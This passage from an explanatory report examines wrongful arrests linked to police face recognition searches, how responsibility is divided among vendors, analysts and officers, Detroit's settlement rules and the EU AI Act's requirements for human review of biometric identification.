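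After the manager posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of whom was a baby. A perfect algorithm would not have prevented this arrest, because the gallery and probe images did show the same man. The mistake was to assume that whoever sent the photographs also appeared in them. Evidence of who controlled the account would have tested that assumption, but comparing the faces again would only have strengthened the false conclusion.

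Something similar may have happened to Richardson. Biometric Update cites a local television report that the seller of the stolen car had used a fake Georgia identity card, and that a deputy's search linked the suspect in the footage to that card. The report does not say whether the card carried Richardson's own photograph.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, responded to Dillon's lawsuit by saying that its results are "never 'matches'" and that failures to investigate further are "a people problem". The manager's case supports the second point, since the search itself produced no error.

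### What the known cases leave out

The ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. When Woodruff's case became public in 2023, she was the sixth person to report one, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The Federation of American Scientists counted "at least nine" as of March 2026, although at least 12 of the arrests on the ACLU's list were already public by then.

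The role of face recognition is disputed in some cases. A woman who sued Detroit police blames it for her arrest, but an assistant chief told FOX 2 Detroit that officers had traced her through a partial number plate and compared the photographs themselves (*Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*).

The true number of arrests is almost certainly higher than 15, because cases take a long time to become public. The ACLU gives dates for 12 arrests and for the first public reports of them. Half of these took about ten months or more to become public. Christopher Gatlin's in St Louis took more than three years, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. Many arrests from 2025 and 2026 may therefore still be unknown.

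Other cases may never come to light, because a person who doesn't know about the search can't report it, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, told The Gander Newsroom that people charged after a face search and a lineup are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face.

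The count also covers only arrests by police. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters. False matches led its staff to confront customers, expel some of them and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match could get an American citizen detained or deported.

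Police can point to much larger numbers of useful results. The Federation reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years using it. London's Metropolitan Police reported 100 arrests with mounted cameras, including one of a man suspected of kidnapping, and police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children. These figures show that the technology produces leads that police would otherwise lack. But an arrest does not prove that the identification was correct, and the New York figure may include undiscovered mistakes.

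The 15 cases come from the whole country over several years and include only those that became public, so dividing 15 by the number of arrests would not give an error rate. No one publishes how many wrong leads did no harm because a detective checked an alibi and ruled the person out. Detroit's former police chief James Craig estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. That was a guess, but if it was roughly right, detectives must have discarded most of the wrong leads.

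Without knowing how many wrong leads police received, we can't tell from the number of wrongful arrests what to fix. Suppose two police forces each make five wrongful arrests. The first received 50 wrong leads and acted on one in ten, while the second received 500 and acted on one in a hundred. The first force needs better detective work, and the second needs better searches or a higher threshold.

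Detroit police have completed an audit of the arrest warrants they obtained with face recognition since 2017, according to BridgeDetroit. Such an audit could uncover more wrongful arrests, but it would not cover wrong leads that detectives dropped before seeking a warrant.

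## Who is responsible for the decision

A person can be responsible for a wrongful arrest because they helped cause it, could have known it was wrong, or have to answer for it in law. In Robert Williams's case, these were different groups of people. The arrest depended on the engineers whose algorithm ranked him ninth, the examiner who chose him, the security consultant who picked out his photograph, the detective who requested a warrant and the magistrate who approved it. Not all of them could have known how weak the case was. The examiner knew that another algorithm had not listed Williams, and the detective knew that the consultant had seen only the video, but the magistrate knew neither.

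Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the company that made the algorithm or the state police who ran the search. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises his claims that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant request, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had failed to train its officers. The city settled in 2024 without admitting liability, so no court decided who was at fault.

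### How a candidate list divides responsibility

If a passport gate opens for an impostor, the software has given a wrong answer, and an investigator can look for the cause in the algorithm or the threshold. A candidate list shows only which records are most similar to the probe, so it can be correct even if everyone on it is innocent. After a wrongful arrest, each person involved can therefore accurately describe their own part and blame somebody else.

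| Who | What they decided | What they knew | What they can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software ranks faces | Its error rates in tests | The software only ranked resemblance, and an analyst chose the name |
| Analyst | Which candidate to report | The other candidates, their ranks and the quality of the image | The report gave only a lead, and the officer had to investigate it |
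| Officer | Whether to seek an arrest | The suspect's alibi and what the witness had really seen | A trained analyst and a witness both identified the suspect |

The officer makes the most harmful decision but may never learn how many other people the search returned. The analyst has that information but may never hear about the alibi.

The people who develop the software, run the search and make the arrest often work for different organisations. In Florida, IDEMIA supplies the algorithms for the shared face recognition system, and the Pinellas County sheriff's office maintains its database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million licence photographs. According to Biometric Update, 221 local, state and federal agencies can search it. An officer who makes a wrongful arrest may therefore work for a different agency from the person who ran the search, and the officer's agency may have no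 contract with the company whose software ranked the faces.

### "Lead only" rules

Police forces usually deal with this division by declaring that a search result is only an investigative lead, not evidence of identity. The Pinellas sheriff's office relied on this principle in its response to Robert Dillon's lawsuit, saying that results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently.

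The sheriff's statement correctly describes a candidate list. In the earlier example of a gallery of a million people, a listed candidate had only a 4.5% chance of being the person sought. But a disclaimer makes the officer responsible for checking the result without necessarily providing the information needed to do so. The report on Williams included the warning but left out the other candidates.

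The rule as usually worded is also easy to satisfy. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit's first face recognition policy, which the city's civilian police board approved in 2019, treated a match as only a lead and barred police from using it as the sole basis for an arrest. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a face recognition search, but the search was not the sole basis for the arrest because a witness had also picked her out of a photo lineup. The rule does little good if police can satisfy it by having a witness judge the same resemblance that the search found.

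### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change its procedures (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, Associated Press). The full agreement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Many of the agreement's terms address particular failures in his case.

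| What happened in Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police obtained a warrant with a lead and a photo array | Police need additional independent and reliable evidence |
| The witness had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
| A detective told the witness about the "match" | Police may not tell witnesses that they used face recognition |
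| The detective on the case showed the photographs | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows them one at a time |
| The warrant request called the result a "hit" | Police must attach the lead report to the request |
| The lead report did not reveal that the licence was out of date | The report must date the photograph and any others of the same person in the database |

Before any photo lineup, a supervisor must also confirm that evidence independent of the face recognition lead links the suspect to the crime. This closes the gap in the 2019 policy, which let police use a lead to justify a lineup and then use both to justify an arrest.

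Other rules make named people responsible for each step. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign every lead, and two commanding officers must approve any resulting arrest or warrant request. If prosecutors bring charges, the investigator must give them the reports on the search. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* emphasises that this information can alert detectives, courts and lawyers to evidence in a suspect's favour. An officer who breaks the policy faces dismissal.

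The lead report must also warn that a result will "always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. Few official documents state so plainly that every candidate a search returns may be the wrong person.

The report form still omits the candidate's rank and score, which the examiner knows, though it has a space for the number of photographs the search returned. A magistrate who received this form in a case like Williams's would learn that the search had produced hundreds of photographs, but not that eight people had ranked above the suspect. The rules also don't require the second examiner to judge the faces without knowing the first examiner's answer.

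The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and until then the police may not propose weaker rules. The settlement also required the audit of earlier cases, in which auditors had to identify arrests and warrants based only on a lead, or on a lead and a lineup, and report them to prosecutors. When BridgeDetroit asked for the findings in 2026, the department did not immediately provide a summary.

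### Nine searches in 2025

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules. Ramis Wadood, one of Williams's lawyers, told BridgeDetroit that the policies were having their intended effect, but that the number of searches should be zero.

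Running fewer searches exposes fewer innocent people to the risk of wrongful arrest, but it doesn't show that police make better decisions about the searches they still run. The 100 searches in 2023 led to one publicly known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. If each search still had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a wrongful arrest, there would be a more than 90% chance that nine searches led to none. So a year without a known wrongful arrest would be likely even if the department's decisions had not improved.

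The share of searches that produce a lead has also fallen, from 60% of 115 requests in 2020 to one of nine searches in 2025. If the true rate were still 60%, a year with nine searches would produce one lead or none only about once in 260 times, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Examiners may now require a closer resemblance, police may be submitting harder images, or the searches may cover different photographs. If examiners have become stricter, they will make fewer false matches but miss more of the right people. Nobody has published whether the eight searches without a lead were correct rejections or misses.

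The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated policy between 1 January and 14 September 2025. This is evidence that officers followed the rules on when to search, but a search that complies with policy can still return an innocent person's name.

To find out whether decisions improved, the department would need to record whether the person named in each lead turned out to be the offender, what evidence ruled out those who were not, and how far the investigation had gone when they were ruled out. It would also need to follow cases in which a search found nobody or detectives decided not to ask for one. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or a conviction.

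The searches do not seem to have moved elsewhere. Detroit police can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them, but the Detroit department says its reports include those requests. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who wanted $1,000 to produce the records.

### The European rule that two people must agree

The European Union's AI Act also relies on human review, but it applies to many more organisations. It classes remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. These systems identify people without their active participation, usually at a distance. The European Commission's example is software that compares a security camera picture with an indexed collection of pictures from the internet. Software that only verifies a traveller's passport photograph does not count as remote biometric identification.

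According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act also requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets reviewers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result.

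In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This exception covers the authorities that can arrest or deport someone after a mistake, but a company that misidentifies a customer generally could not use it.

Even where the two-person rule applies, the Act requires separate verification but does not require it to be blind. The second reviewer may therefore know that a colleague has already confirmed the match, as the FBI's verifier did in the Madrid fingerprint case.

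The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out further rules for searches of recorded images, as they stood before the 2026 amendments. Police who use an automated identification system to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

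Under the Act, police need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". The detective with a still from a shop camera would probably not need permission to find out who the man is, but would need it to search other recordings for him once he was a suspect. The Act thus puts fewer controls on the kind of search that made Williams and Dillon suspects than on later searches for a person police have already identified.

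Some protections apply to both kinds of search. Police may not search without a link to a crime, a threat of a crime or a missing person. They must document each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of the system. This last rule has the same weakness as Detroit's 2019 policy, because an officer can add a photo lineup and say the decision no longer rests solely on the software.

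None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new dates for them:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules begin to apply to high-risk uses such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were in use before December 2027 |

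A system already in use by December 2027 does not fall under the rules until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime. A police force that keeps its existing software could therefore run searches until then without following the two-person rule or the 48-hour rule, unless national law requires something similar.

### When producing a score is the decision

A court case about credit scores involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the results to banks. A woman whom the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data the company held, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal what went into the calculation or how much each item counted. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

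Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated, so the dispute was over whether a score could count as a decision when a bank still had to accept or reject the customer.

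In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a probability is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain the decision but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same problem can arise when an analyst knows the whole candidate list and an officer receives one name.

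Under the ruling, a company may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic of the calculation.

It is less certain how far the ruling extends beyond credit scores. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) called it groundbreaking for AI-based decisions generally. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how closely banks followed the scores. A company whose customers often disregard its scores could argue that its case is different. A separate EU directive governs how police use personal data to investigate crime, so the ruling does not establish that a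 police candidate list is an automated decision.

The "draws strongly" test also measures how much people depend on a system, not whether they correct its mistakes. Suppose a shop's software flags 100 customers as known thieves and is right about 98 of them. One guard expels the 98 thieves and lets the two innocent customers stay. Another expels 96 of the thieves and both innocent customers. Both guards followed the software 98 times, but only the first protected the innocent customers from its mistakes.

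### Whether human review protects anyone

Some critics argue that human review often provides somebody to blame without making the decision safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and so protects the reputation of the technology.

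Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that promising oversight can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for adopting it. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both before the system comes into use.

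The experiments with reviewers support much of this argument. People rejected correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones, and passport reviewers were right on only about half of their candidate lists. The protection a reviewer adds depends on how often they confirm the right person compared with how often they confirm a look-alike. The table shows three invented reviewers, each judging a candidate who has a 4.5% chance of being the person sought before the review.

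| Reviewer | Confirms the right person | Confirms a look-alike | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the right person after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everyone | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 4.7% |
| Often fooled | 90% | 30% | 3 | 12% |
| Seldom fooled | 90% | 5% | 18 | 46% |

The first reviewer's confirmation adds almost no evidence, but a detective who reads that an analyst confirmed the match may feel much more confident. That false confidence can make the review worse than none. Even after the third reviewer confirms the match, the candidate is still probably the wrong person.

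The crumple-zone argument fits some people in the wrongful arrest cases better than others. An examiner who has to match a blurred image to one of hundreds of look-alikes has limited control over whether the result is right, while a detective who leaves an alibi or a witness's doubts out of a warrant application has a great deal. The Pinellas sheriff's description of such failures as "a people problem" is fair to that extent, but it doesn't explain why 221 agencies can search the system or what each must show about its investigators to get access.

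There are also good reasons to have a person make the decision. A person can use evidence the algorithm never receives, such as a work record or a visible difference. Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms. An officer who carefully compared either of them with the person in the footage could have stopped the case. An official can also explain a decision under oath, as the examiner in Williams's case did, and a suspect can argue with an official before the decision becomes final. The GDPR reflects this by giving people a right to human intervention in many of the automated decisions it permits.

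Green's criticism implies that an agency should not count human review as protection until it has measured how often its own reviewers reject wrong candidates. It does not require removing the human decision. Without that decision, police would arrest whoever scored above a threshold, which would be far worse with a large gallery and a poor image.

### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake only if the reviewer could have recognised it and was free to act differently. Recognising a wrong candidate takes training in how people misjudge faces and search results, and enough time to compare the images. At a minute per candidate, comparing all 486 results of the search that led to Williams would take about eight hours. An agency that allows only an hour has decided that the reviewer will skip most of the list, so it shares responsibility for what the reviewer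 overlooks.

A reviewer also needs error rates for the software and for human judgments on similar images. Without them, the reviewer can see that a candidate resembles the probe but can't tell how often such a candidate turns out to be a different person. The reviewer must be free to answer "none of these" without a detective or supervisor treating the search as a failure. Someone also has to tell the reviewer when an alibi or later evidence shows that a candidate was wrong.

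Neither Detroit nor the EU provides for all of this.

| What a reviewer needs | Detroit's rules | Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Compulsory for officers who request searches | Compulsory |
| Time | No minimum | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
| Error rates | General warnings without figures | Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits |
| Freedom to answer "none" | Examiners can report no lead and must refuse unsuitable images | Reviewers must be able to disregard any result |
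| Feedback | No routine feedback to examiners | No routine feedback to reviewers |

Training is the easiest of these to check, because an agency can count who has completed it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face recognition services. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), it found that all seven began using the services without requiring training. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches in total while they had no training requirement. Some of the people who ran them may have had training anyway, but at the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed a face recognition course. FBI officials had told colleagues responsible for ethics and privacy that training was compulsory for certain staff, but in practice the bureau only recommended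 it.

The agencies have since tightened their rules. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. In June 2024, the investigations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement began limiting new Clearview AI accounts to trained staff, with a yearly check. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a compulsory course for anyone who uses such services in future. GAO considers its training recommendations fulfilled, and its three open recommendations concern privacy. But its updates, which run to January 2026, include no new figure for how many of the people running searches at the FBI have taken the course.
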